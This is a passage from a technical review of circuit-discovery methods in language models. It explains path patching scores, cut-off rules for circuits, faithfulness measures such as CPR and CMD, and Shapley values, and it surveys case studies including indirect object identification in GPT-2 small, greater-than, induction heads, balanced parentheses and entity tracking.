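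where Cps, the compensation component, is whatever the first two terms leave over. The layer $f_1$ of the four-path network shows what this does. It receives 1 from the input and 2 from $f_0$, and its output is −2. The 1 alone would give 0 and the 2 alone would give −1, so the compensation component is −1, half of the layer's output. Chen and colleagues don't count compensation components as parts of a path. Their decomposition is exact, but it achieves this by moving the interactions into terms that belong to no path.

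The third step is there because one prompt can call on several abilities. After "Generate a question with a", the model predicts "question", repeating a pattern from earlier in the text. Chen and colleagues call this the induction skill. One altered text ends in "the" instead of "a", which removes the pattern, and the other consists only of the last token. A chain that also appears in the circuits for those texts probably does something other than induction. The score of a path $p$ is a proportion:

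$$\text{Eff}(p) = \frac{\text{samples with } p \text{ in the original circuit only}}{\text{all samples}}$$

Paths that score above a threshold δ become skill paths. The ranking is by frequency, so a path that appears in 90% of the circuits ranks above one that appears in 40%, even if the second has a much larger effect on the logits. The score also has no sign, so it can't distinguish helpful paths from harmful ones.

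Chen and colleagues tested the result by removing between 325 and 622 skill paths from the circuits. The proportion of samples where the circuit still gave the original token fell from 100% to 8% or less. Removing 500 random paths lowered it to 18–30%, so the skill paths do matter to the output. It's less clear that each set of paths belongs to its own skill, because removing the paths for the most advanced skill, learning from examples in the prompt, also reduced accuracy to about zero on prompts that only need information from the previous token. Chen and colleagues argue that advanced skills contain simpler ones. That would explain this drop, but so would general-purpose paths that every prediction needs.

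Skill paths deliberately leave out the other abilities that contribute to a prediction, so they are not full circuits, and Chen and colleagues don't expect them to reproduce the model's output.

### Where to cut off the list

With a fixed threshold τ, the researcher keeps every part whose score, or absolute score, is above τ. The size of the circuit then depends on the scale of the metric. A threshold of 0.1 on a logit difference is not equivalent to 0.1 on a difference in probabilities, and the same threshold can give a large circuit on one task and an empty one on another.

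Some programs apply the threshold while they remove edges. ACDC, an automated circuit discovery program that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, works backward from the output and drops edges whose effect is too small. Chen and colleagues used a similar search in their first version, but they set one edge to zero at a time and left it out of all later tests if the model's top prediction stayed the same. This can find redundant parts, such as the two identical sub-circuits in Wang and colleagues' toy model. Once the search drops one, the other becomes necessary and stays, so the order of testing determines which one remains.

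Andersen and colleagues use a threshold that adapts to the scores, in a procedure called automatic path patching that they take from earlier work by Zhang and Nanda. It works back from the logits as the manual search does, and at each receiver it decides which heads to keep:

1. Calculate the mean $\bar{X}$ and the standard deviation $\text{SD}(X)$ of the scores.
2. Keep each head whose score $x$ satisfies $|x| - |\bar{X}| > K \cdot \text{SD}(X)$.
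3. If no score in the list exceeds a small value ε, keep none of the heads.

Step 3 is needed because some scores always stand out from the rest, even when all of them are noise. Andersen and colleagues also raise the constant for senders in early layers:

$$K' = K + \frac{2}{\sqrt{l_s H}}$$

Here $l_s$ is the sender's layer and $H$ is the number of heads. With 12 heads, this adds 0.58 in layer 1 and 0.17 in layer 11, so early heads must meet a higher threshold.

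Under this rule, one very strong head can raise the threshold enough to exclude a moderately strong one from the circuit. Suppose 142 of GPT-2 small's heads score 0, one scores 0.5 and one scores 3. With $K = 2$ and no layer adjustment, the threshold is about 0.53, so the head that scores 0.5 is excluded. If the strongest head had also scored 0, the threshold would be about 0.09 and the same head would be included.

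Andersen and colleagues try four values of $K$ from 1 to 2.5 and four of ε from 0.001 to 0.02. They take the smallest circuit that restores at least 75% of the logit difference, or the best-performing circuit if none reaches 75%. The final cut-off therefore depends on scores for whole circuits as well as the ranking of heads. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the procedure selected a circuit of 21 heads that restored 97% of the logit difference.

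The simplest rule is top-k, which sorts the parts and takes the first k. It fixes the size in advance, which makes circuits from different methods comparable. But the selected edges may not connect, as Mueller and colleagues point out, so there may be no route from the input to the logits. Greedy construction is meant to help with this:

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the logits.
2. Among all edges that lead into a node already in the circuit, add the one with the highest score or absolute score.
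3. Add the node where that edge begins.
4. Repeat until the circuit has the required number of edges.
5. Delete every node and edge with nothing leading into it or nothing leading out of it, and repeat until none are left.

Every edge added this way has a route to the output, but it may have no route from the input. In the four-path network, greedy construction by absolute score first adds f0 → y, f1 → y and f0 → f1, which all have an absolute score of 2. None of them starts at the input, so the last step deletes all three. The edge x → f0 would connect them to the input, but it scores zero and comes last. Greedy construction by signed score does better, because its first three edges are f0 → y, x → y and x → f0, which form a working circuit.

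Hanna and colleagues had a similar problem with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate every edge's patching effect at once. Their task was subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. The deletion step removed every edge from circuits of 100 and 200 edges, and left only 807 edges in a circuit of 1,000. The other methods they tested avoided this by giving a high score to an edge essential for the task, the one from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer.

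Hanna and colleagues found that greedy construction produced more faithful circuits than top-k. Mueller and colleagues needed greedy construction for only one of their methods and used top-k for the rest. The better choice probably depends on whether the scores are high along whole routes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes how Nikankin and colleagues have since replaced these rules with more elaborate ones, including a fixed share of positive edges and integer programming.

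### Measuring the circuits

To compare the resulting circuits, Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ to a model $N$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the task metric, usually the logit difference, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with everything patched. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 2.9, its faithfulness is 2.4/3, or 0.8. Reversing the sign of the metric leaves the ratio unchanged, so faithfulness avoids the confusion over signs that affects contribution scores.

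Faithfulness has no upper limit, because a circuit that leaves out parts that hurt performance can do better than the full model. Whether a faithfulness of 2 is desirable depends on the aim.

Mueller and colleagues therefore split faithfulness into two measures, one for finding what drives a behaviour and one for reproducing the model's full algorithm. Both cover a series of circuits $C_k$, where $k$ is the proportion of the model's edges in the circuit. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1:

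$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk$$

A higher CPR means the circuits perform better. A CMD of 0 means they match the model at every size. Using many sizes removes the need to justify any one cut-off.

Mueller and colleagues measure ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to 100%, and estimate the areas with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Because the small sizes are closely spaced, they contribute little to the total. The circuit with half of the edges has a weight of about 0.4, while all the circuits with 5% or less have a combined weight of about 0.07. Two methods can therefore have nearly the same CPR even if they differ greatly at 1–2% of the edges, the size of circuit that Hanna and colleagues, for example, look for.

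The weights also explain why random circuits have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75 on IOI in GPT-2 small. A series of circuits that do nothing until every edge is present would have the same values.

### Two rankings of the same four paths

Mueller and colleagues build the circuits for CPR by signed ranking and those for CMD by absolute ranking.

The four-path network is small enough for us to follow both rankings to the end. Its output is 1 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual input, so a circuit's faithfulness equals its output. If two paths have the same absolute score, the one with the positive score goes first.

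| Paths in the circuit | Signed ranking adds | Faithfulness | Absolute ranking adds | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | through f0 (+2) | 2 | through f0 (+2) | 2 |
| 2 | direct (+1) | 3 | through both (−2) | 1 |
| 3 | through f1 (−1) | 3 | direct (+1) | 2 |
| 4 | through both (−2) | 1 | through f1 (−1) | 1 |

Each step adds a quarter of the paths. For the signed ranking, the trapezoidal rule gives

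$$\text{CPR} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{0}{2} + 2 + 3 + 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 2.125$$

The distances from 1 are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 0, which gives a CMD of 1.375. The absolute ranking has a CPR of 1.375 and a CMD of 0.625. Each ranking does better on the measure it suits, the absolute ranking on CMD and the other on CPR.

The tie-break makes a surprising difference. If the harmful path goes first in each tie, the absolute ranking begins with the path through both layers, and the faithfulness of the first circuit is −1 instead of 2. The CPR drops to 0.125 and the CMD rises to 0.875. Exact ties are rare in a real model, but near-ties are not, and a little noise in the scores can change their order.

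Adding the third path in the signed ranking has no effect, even though the path scores −1. That score is the path's effect when the other path into $f_1$ is also active, and this circuit does not yet include that other path.

Real models also contain circuits that separate the right name from the wrong one far more strongly than the full model does. Mueller and colleagues scored the edges of GPT-2 small for IOI by exact patching, and the signed ranking gave a CPR of 2.30. On Google's Gemma-2 2B, a refined version of EAP gave a CPR of 3.20.

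For exact patching on IOI, Mueller and colleagues also report a CMD of 0.02. The two numbers can't describe the same circuits, because for any single series

$$\text{CMD} \ge |1 - \text{CPR}|$$

and a CPR of 2.30 would require a CMD of at least 1.30. They come from two series built from the same scores. A reader who sees them side by side could easily think that one circuit both doubles the model's performance and copies it almost perfectly.

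Brunello and colleagues report a CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02 for IPE with counterfactual inputs on IOI in GPT-2 small. If the search had kept only helpful paths, as the published algorithm does, the signed and absolute rankings would be identical, and the same inequality would make these values impossible. Either that run also kept some harmful paths, or it used separate scores for each measure.

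A circuit with a faithfulness of exactly 1 can still be missing important parts. In the four-path network, the direct path alone has a faithfulness of 1 because the effects of the three missing paths cancel out. The direct path plus the path through $f_1$ also scores 1, and so does the pair that the absolute ranking selects. None of these three circuits is complete, meaning that it includes every important part, even the harmful ones. Hanna and colleagues wanted complete circuits but could not verify that they had found any. One test for completeness, which they describe as resource-intensive, makes random changes to both the circuit and the model and checks whether the two still behave alike.

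A test that takes less compute measures the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit. It assumes that if a circuit is complete, the rest of the model should be useless for the task. Mueller and colleagues doubt that this is a good signal, because it is easy to break a model without removing the whole circuit. The example supports their doubt. The three paths other than the direct one have a joint output of 0, so the direct path would wrongly pass as a complete circuit.

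### Scores that depend on the rest of the circuit

A contribution score measures a path's effect when the rest of the model is intact, but a small circuit leaves out nearly everything else. In the four-path network, the two negative paths have scores of −1 and −2, which sum to −3 and overstate their joint effect of −2. Adding each path alone to an empty circuit gives 0 and −1, which sum to −1 and understate the effect of adding both.

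Mueller and colleagues suspect this is one reason exact edge patching does not always produce the best circuits in their benchmark. Patching measures each edge's effect without error, but building a circuit requires removing many edges at once.

Shapley values, the weighted averages from the previous section, take account of this. An equivalent way to define them is to imagine building the full model from the empty circuit, one part at a time, in a random order. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the metric at the moment when it joins:

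$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}) - V(S_\pi^i)\big]$$

Here π is the order, $S_\pi^i$ is the set of parts that come before part $i$, and $V$ is the metric. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) lists the properties that uniquely determine this formula. A part that never changes the result gets zero, two parts that are always interchangeable get the same value, and if the metric is the sum of two others, each part's value is the sum of its values under those two. The parts' values also add up to the total effect, as the four paths' values of 1, 2, −0.5 and −1.5 did earlier.

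Patching one part at a time is a leave-one-out method. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) proves that leave-one-out values cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. Ranking by path patching scores is therefore not a faster way to compute a Shapley ranking, though the two rankings may often agree.

In the example, both methods do lead to the same circuits, and therefore the same CPR and CMD, if ties go to the positive path. Shapley values don't predict a particular circuit's output either, because a fair division of the total doesn't have to match the output of every subset. The path through $f_0$ and the path through both layers have values of 2 and −1.5, which sum to 0.5, but a circuit made of these two paths has an output of 1.

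The main obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs the metric for every subset, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling random orders. Each order takes about as many runs as patching every part once, so 1,000 orders take about 1,000 times as many runs as an ordinary ranking.

They use two shortcuts. The first skips the early part of each order, where so little of the network is present that it doesn't work at all. Random circuits in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark do almost nothing even with half of the edges, which suggests that this shortcut would also save a lot of time in language models. The second treats the search for the top k parts as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best slot machines with few tries. The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on each part's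 score and only samples parts that could still fall on either side of the cut-off. In an image network with 2,976 filters (groups of neurons that detect one pattern), this reduced the samples per filter from about 100,000 to under 10,000 for most filters, and the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.988 with that of the slower method.

Ghorbani and Zou then ranked the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a network that classifies photographs. Fixing the top 10 at their average output reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and fixing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Doing the same to 20 random filters had no effect. The ranking finds filters that the network needs, but random filters are an easy baseline to beat. A ranking made by removing one filter at a time would be a more useful comparison for path patching.

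More recent work applies Shapley values to other parts of networks. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same sampling methods on neurons in networks that learn one task after another. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) assigns Shapley values to the query, key and value inputs of a single attention head, each of which can come from the original or the counterfactual prompt. Three inputs have only eight combinations, so the exact values are practical to compute, and they add up to the head's total importance.

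## Case studies: what path patching rankings found in single tasks

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to study a single task, IOI in GPT-2 small, and other researchers have since used similar rankings on other tasks and in larger models. These case studies can uncover how a model does something and can reveal unexpected behaviour. They can't establish how often such rankings are right, because nobody knows the true circuit for any of these tasks. Wang and colleagues picked IOI partly because a simple algorithm solves it, so their success is weaker evidence that the method works on tasks without such an algorithm.

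### Ranking the IOI heads

The first ranking took the logits as the receiver and tested all 144 heads at the last word of the sentence, where the model has to predict the name. Only a few heads had a large effect, all of them in the last layers. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had large positive contribution scores, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 had large negative ones. (Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from 0.)

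A score measures how much a head matters but doesn't explain what it does, so Wang and colleagues also studied how the heads behave. On average, the three helpful heads put 59% of their attention on the indirect object. To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers fed single names through each head's weights, as though the head were attending only to that name, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name mover heads. The two harmful heads also attend to names but lower those names' logits, so the researchers called them negative name mover heads.

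Wang and colleagues next looked for the earlier heads that the name movers depend on. They traced only the name movers' queries, because the values seemed only to copy and the keys come from too early in the sentence to carry much information about the task. This restriction was their own judgement rather than a result of the ranking. Four heads stood out, and patching them all at once made the name movers attend more to the subject, "John", so these heads normally reduce attention to it. They then repeated the search on the inputs of these four heads, and again on the inputs of the heads it found, which led back to the early layers.

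| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark each word with the word before it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same thing, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary" |
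| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over if the name movers fail |

These 26 heads make up the published circuit. Mean-ablating every head outside it leaves a logit difference of 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56.

One of the surprises was what the S-inhibition heads pass on. They could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John", or to avoid the position where "John" first stood. Wang and colleagues patched these heads with values from altered sentences, in which the name, the position or both were different, and found that a simple sum fits the results well:

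$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position information is right and −1 if it points to the other name. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. Position has more than twice the weight of the name in the formula. When both are swapped, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16.

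Heads 0.1 and 3.0 affect the S-inhibition heads through both their values and their keys, and the two effects have opposite signs. Any single score for these heads would mix the two effects, so it helps to score the routes separately.

### Removing the top of the ranking

When Wang and colleagues knocked out GPT-2 small's three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, much less than the ranking by direct effect suggests. They then repeated the path patching experiment on the damaged model and got a different ranking. Several heads that had helped only slightly became the main contributors, and head 10.7 went from harmful to helpful.

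The eight backup name movers come from this second ranking. Wang and colleagues kept the heads that had an effect above 2% and didn't belong to another group, and they call the 2% cut-off arbitrary. Four of the eight heads behave much like name movers and two copy both names equally, but head 11.2 favors the subject and head 9.7 lowers the logit of the name it attends to.

This is a serious problem for reading a ranking as a list of the parts a model needs. The name movers' scores were correct for the intact model, but they don't predict the effect of removing a head when later heads can change their output in response. The backup heads looked unimportant in the original ranking for the same reason.

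### Why some heads push against the answer

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred, the head finds the previous occurrence and lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict "love" again, and lowering its logit makes "war" more likely. In IOI, the right answer is a word that has already occurred, so the head lowers the right answer's logit, even though this behaviour is generally useful.

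To measure how much of the head this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from its direct effect except copy suppression. They compared the resulting change in the model's output with the change from removing the whole direct effect:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{whole direct effect removed}}}$$

$\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence from the model's normal predictions. The result was 76.9%. McDougall and colleagues also found that removing the head's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from an overconfident model into an underconfident one. This fits Wang and colleagues' guess that negative heads hedge the model's predictions, but McDougall and colleagues note that this hedging could be a side effect of suppressing copies.

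Copy suppression also accounts for part of what happens when the name movers are gone. Researchers call this self-repair, meaning that later parts of a network compensate for damage to earlier ones. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly before the negative heads act, so there is less for them to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's contribution to the logit difference before the knockout ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$), and calculated its share of the repair:

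$$\text{share of self-repair} = \frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

A head that becomes less harmful counts as much toward the repair as one that becomes more helpful. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39% of the repair. This explains why head 10.7 does less harm after the knockout, but it doesn't obviously explain why the head starts to help.

The backup heads instead attend less to a name when the name movers are already predicting it, so removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to it more and copy it. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, can't fully explain why the model learned to compensate. Wang and colleagues had guessed that it was the reason, but McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, in a weaker form, in models trained without dropout.

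The two groups are easy to confuse. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a rerun of the IOI analysis with activation patching, which took about seven minutes on an ordinary processor. The rerun found the same three helpful heads and a strongly negative score for head 10.7, but the paper calls 10.7 a backup head. Backup heads score near zero or slightly positive in the intact model, so the strongly negative score suggests that 10.7 belongs to the other group.

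McDougall and colleagues warn that methods that look only for helpful parts will miss negative heads and give an unfaithful picture of the model. Andersen and colleagues make a similar complaint about circuits found by automated programs.

### Is the IOI circuit complete?

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that leaves out the negative heads, the backup heads and some of the weaker early heads. They describe it as having 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit. Its logit difference is within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's is off by 0.46. Perhaps the simpler circuit comes closer because some of the heads it leaves out raise the logit difference and others lower it, so the omissions roughly cancel.

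To see what the simpler circuit lacks, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. For a set of heads $K$ inside a circuit $C$, the incompleteness score is

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ is the full model, and $C \setminus K$ means the circuit without the heads in $K$. A complete circuit should have a low score for every choice of $K$. If $K$ is the three name movers, the model carries on with its backup heads, but the simpler circuit has none.

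There are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible sets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some. When they removed random sets or whole groups, the full circuit had low scores and the simpler one didn't. Then they built sets one head at a time, looking for high scores, and the full circuit scored as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The simpler circuit did about as badly on this test. The sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

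They also tested for minimality, which asks whether each head in the circuit is needed. For each head $v$ they looked for a set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ makes a clear difference once $K$ is gone:

$$\big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big|$$

Every head passed, with a change of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. Some of the results bear directly on ranking:

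| Head removed | Heads already removed | Logit difference before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 (name mover) | None | 2.62 | 2.26 |
| 10.0 (name mover) | 9.9 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| 9.6 (name mover) | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| 10.7 (negative) | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 |
| 0.1 (duplicate token) | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| 9.0 (backup) | All other name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 |

A gap of 0.46 would put the whole circuit at 3.10, but the first row starts from 2.62, so these values are best compared with one another. Head 9.6 is one of the three most helpful heads by direct effect, yet removing it after the other two raises the logit difference. Head 0.1, in the first layer, has the largest change of all 26 heads, at 1.30. Because Wang and colleagues chose a different $K$ for each head, the changes don't form a proper ranking, but they show how much a head's apparent importance depends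 on which other heads are present.

The best evidence for the mechanism may come from testing a prediction, not from path patching scores. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more errors when the other name is repeated too. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a sentence of the same length about John, whose name was already repeated, the error rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

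### Greater-than

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. They measured success as the total probability of all two-digit numbers above 32 minus that of the rest. This difference averages 81.7% over many start years. The counterfactual input changes the start year to 1701, so a patched part will favour any number above 01.

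The IOI study had treated MLP layers as part of the connections between heads. Here they are nodes with scores of their own. Hanna and colleagues worked backward in four steps, which they call iterative path patching:

1. Patch the direct route to the logits from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 have the largest effects.
2. Patch the routes into MLP 11. It depends mostly on the three MLP layers before it.
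3. Patch the routes into MLP 10. Since MLP 10 affects the logits both directly and through MLP 11, patch both continuations at once.
4. Do the same for MLPs 9 and 8. They depend on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1.

The circuit needs attention heads because an MLP layer can't read from other positions. The heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLP layers then raise the logits of larger numbers. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 also appear in the IOI circuit, where they are induction heads.

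For three of the MLP layers, Hanna and colleagues patched the direct and indirect routes to the logits separately and measured the drop in performance:

| MLP layer | Direct route patched | Indirect routes patched |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

The two columns rank the layers in opposite orders. MLP 8 looks minor if we rank by direct effect, but most of its effect comes through the later layers.

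When only the circuit's paths received the original input, the probability difference was 72.7%, which Hanna and colleagues report as 89.5% of the model's performance. When they instead gave the circuit the counterfactual input and the rest of the model the original, the probability difference fell to −36.6%, so the rest of the model can't do the task alone.

On related prompts, the greater-than circuit recovered 98.8% of GPT-2 small's performance for sentences where something "started" in one year and "ended" in another, and 88.9% for price ranges. It recovered only 67.8% on a rising sequence of years, but adding one MLP layer and two heads raised this to 90.3%. The circuit also explains a mistake that a ranking on the original task alone couldn't have shown. When a sentence gives the end year first and asks for the start year, the right answer is a smaller number, but GPT-2 small still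 uses the greater-than circuit and predicts a larger one.

### Testing an accepted explanation of induction heads

The IOI and greater-than studies used rankings to find a mechanism. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took a mechanism that other researchers had already described and used path patching to measure how much of the model's behavior it explains.

An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred before. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it predicts "athan". In the standard explanation, an earlier head marks "athan" as following "N". When "N" appears again, the induction head attends to a position with that mark and copies the token from it.

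Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this explanation in a small model with two layers of eight heads and no MLP layers, using 100,000 web texts. They expressed it as a list of paths for each of the induction heads' three inputs. Tested separately, the lists for the values, queries and keys explained 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3% of the effect of the model's two induction heads on its loss. Tested together, they explained only 28.2%. Each separate test left the other two inputs intact, so it measured only part of what the explanation missed.

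They then added paths in three rounds:

| Hypothesis | What it adds | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | – | 28.2% |
| Positional | First-layer heads can also pass on the token at their own position | 48.6% |
| Long | The match can use the last three tokens instead of one | 55.2% |
| Final | One induction head can also favour words that tend to recur | 73.5% |

Each round addressed a failure in the previous one. The positional paths raised the proportion explained to 72.6% for the queries and 86.2% for the values but barely changed it for the keys, which suggested that the keys depend on tokens further back. The last round was based on signed scores for single words, which showed that the head repeats words even where there is no pattern to continue. The long hypothesis left 24% of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, but 54% on tokens where any kind of copying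 helps.

A hypothesis with more paths usually scores higher, so part of the rise from 28.2% to 73.5% comes from the added paths rather than from insight. The low starting score is more important, because it shows that an explanation can sound complete and name the right heads but still miss most of what those heads do.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried a simple automatic ranking on GPT-2 small, using prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", which the model should continue with a larger number. They ranked the 144 heads by how much patching each one changed the output distribution, and added them to the hypothesis in that order. The first two heads, 9.1 and 8.8, recovered 72.8% of the loss, and the first eight recovered 98.0%. Both of the top heads are also in the greater-than circuit, which is encouraging because the two studies used different prompts and metrics.

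The same experiment shows how the counterfactual affects a ranking. With random noise added to the number, heads 5.6 and 6.1 had a clear effect. The chance that the model continued with any number fell from 88.1% to 82.5% for head 5.6 and 83.9% for head 6.1. Replacing the number with a different one left this chance at about 88%. The researchers suspect that these heads detect the presence of a number, regardless of which number it is.

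### Balanced parentheses

On IOI, helpful and harmful heads compete, but the model nearly always gets the answer right. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that models often get wrong. The model has to close between one and four open parentheses in a line of code, and each of the four possible answers is a single token. Rai and colleagues tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. All seven were perfect with one or two parentheses, but the four GPT-2 models had 0% accuracy with four.

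The right answer was often present inside the model even when its output was wrong. In CodeLlama-7b, a single attention head picked the right token nearly 100% of the time across all four versions of the task, compared with 96% for the whole model. Rai and colleagues concluded that the models have sound components that work across versions of the task, and faulty ones that work on only some versions and add noise on the others. Errors occur when the faulty components outweigh the sound ones.

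Their method, RASteer, ranks the components and then strengthens the best ones. It doesn't use path patching to rank them. Instead, it multiplies each component's output by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes. The ranking has two levels:

1. Count the versions of the task on which the component favours the right token over the other three at least 70% of the time. Components that succeed on more versions rank higher.
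2. Order the components within each group by their F1 score, which combines recall (how often the component promotes the right token when it should) with precision (how often a token it promotes is right).

RASteer then multiplies the outputs of the top components by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised the accuracy of GPT-2 XL from 0% to about 100% on both the three- and four-parenthesis versions of the task. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% on every version, except GPT-2 small on the four-parenthesis one. Strengthening 20 heads did little harm to general coding ability. On a standard coding test, Llama2-7b improved from 11.58% to 17.07%, and two other models changed by less than one percentage point. The parentheses prompts all come from a few templates, and Rai and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the gains.

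For comparison, they also ranked heads by activation patching, as one would to find a circuit, and strengthened those. This worked about as well in models with more than a billion parameters. In the smaller GPT-2 models, it didn't help with four parentheses even when they strengthened 60 heads.

An experiment on GPT-2 Medium suggests why. Strengthening ten heads chosen by RASteer raised the model's accuracy to about 100%. When the researchers also strengthened five circuit heads that act earlier in the text and can't affect the output directly, accuracy dropped to 4%. A model can depend on a head at its normal strength and still fail when the head is twice as strong. So a high contribution score is a poor guide to which heads to strengthen, even if it correctly measures which heads the model uses.

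The two methods also found different solutions. In Pythia-6.9b, their sets of five best heads had only one head in common. Strengthening the other four heads from either set was enough to reach about 100%, while strengthening the shared head alone had no effect.

### Tracking objects in larger models

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) used path patching on models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Their prompts describe three boxes with one object in each, then swap the contents of two boxes and end with a question about what one of them contains. They wanted to know whether a model updates its representation of the boxes' contents as soon as it processes the swap, or accounts for the swap only when it answers.

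They ranked heads by the relative change in the probability of the right object:

$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

Helpful heads have negative values here, so Oh and Demberg took the most negative first. They worked back from the answer in five stages, keeping the top 50, 50, 25, 10 and 10 heads. They took the number of stages and the idea behind the cut-offs from an earlier study of a similar task. After the five stages, they pruned heads that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's accuracy.

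For Gemma-9B, this left 38 of 672 heads, none of them from the last stage. With the other heads fixed at their averages, the circuit chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of the same size, which is about what guessing among three objects would give. The results for the other models were similar:

| Model | Heads in circuit | Model accuracy | Circuit accuracy | Model margin | Circuit margin |
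|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 8.87 | 2.76 |
| Gemma-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 17.83 | 14.10 |
| Llama-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 2.32 |
| Llama-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 4.72 | 3.70 |

The margin measures how far the right object's logit is ahead of the other candidates. Accuracy alone doesn't show large changes in this margin. Gemma-9B's circuit keeps 89% of the model's accuracy but less than a third of its margin. Llama-3B's circuit has the same accuracy as the model and nearly three times its margin, as we would expect from a signed ranking that leaves harmful heads out. Oh and Demberg also warn that their circuits may lack redundant or backup components. Their selection procedure would not have found a head that matters only after another one fails.

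One group of heads in the circuit seems to act as a pointer, passing on where to look rather than what is there. Replacing these heads' attention patterns in Gemma-9B with patterns from a prompt whose answer was in a different place raised the logit of the object at that place in the original prompt by 6.79, but raised the logit of the other prompt's answer by only 0.26. Together with other experiments, this suggests that the model leaves its record of the original contents unchanged and applies the swap when it answers. The mechanism differs in detail between the Gemma and Llama models, so a circuit found in one model may not carry over to another. Path patching Gemma-12B took about 16 hours on one high-end GPU.

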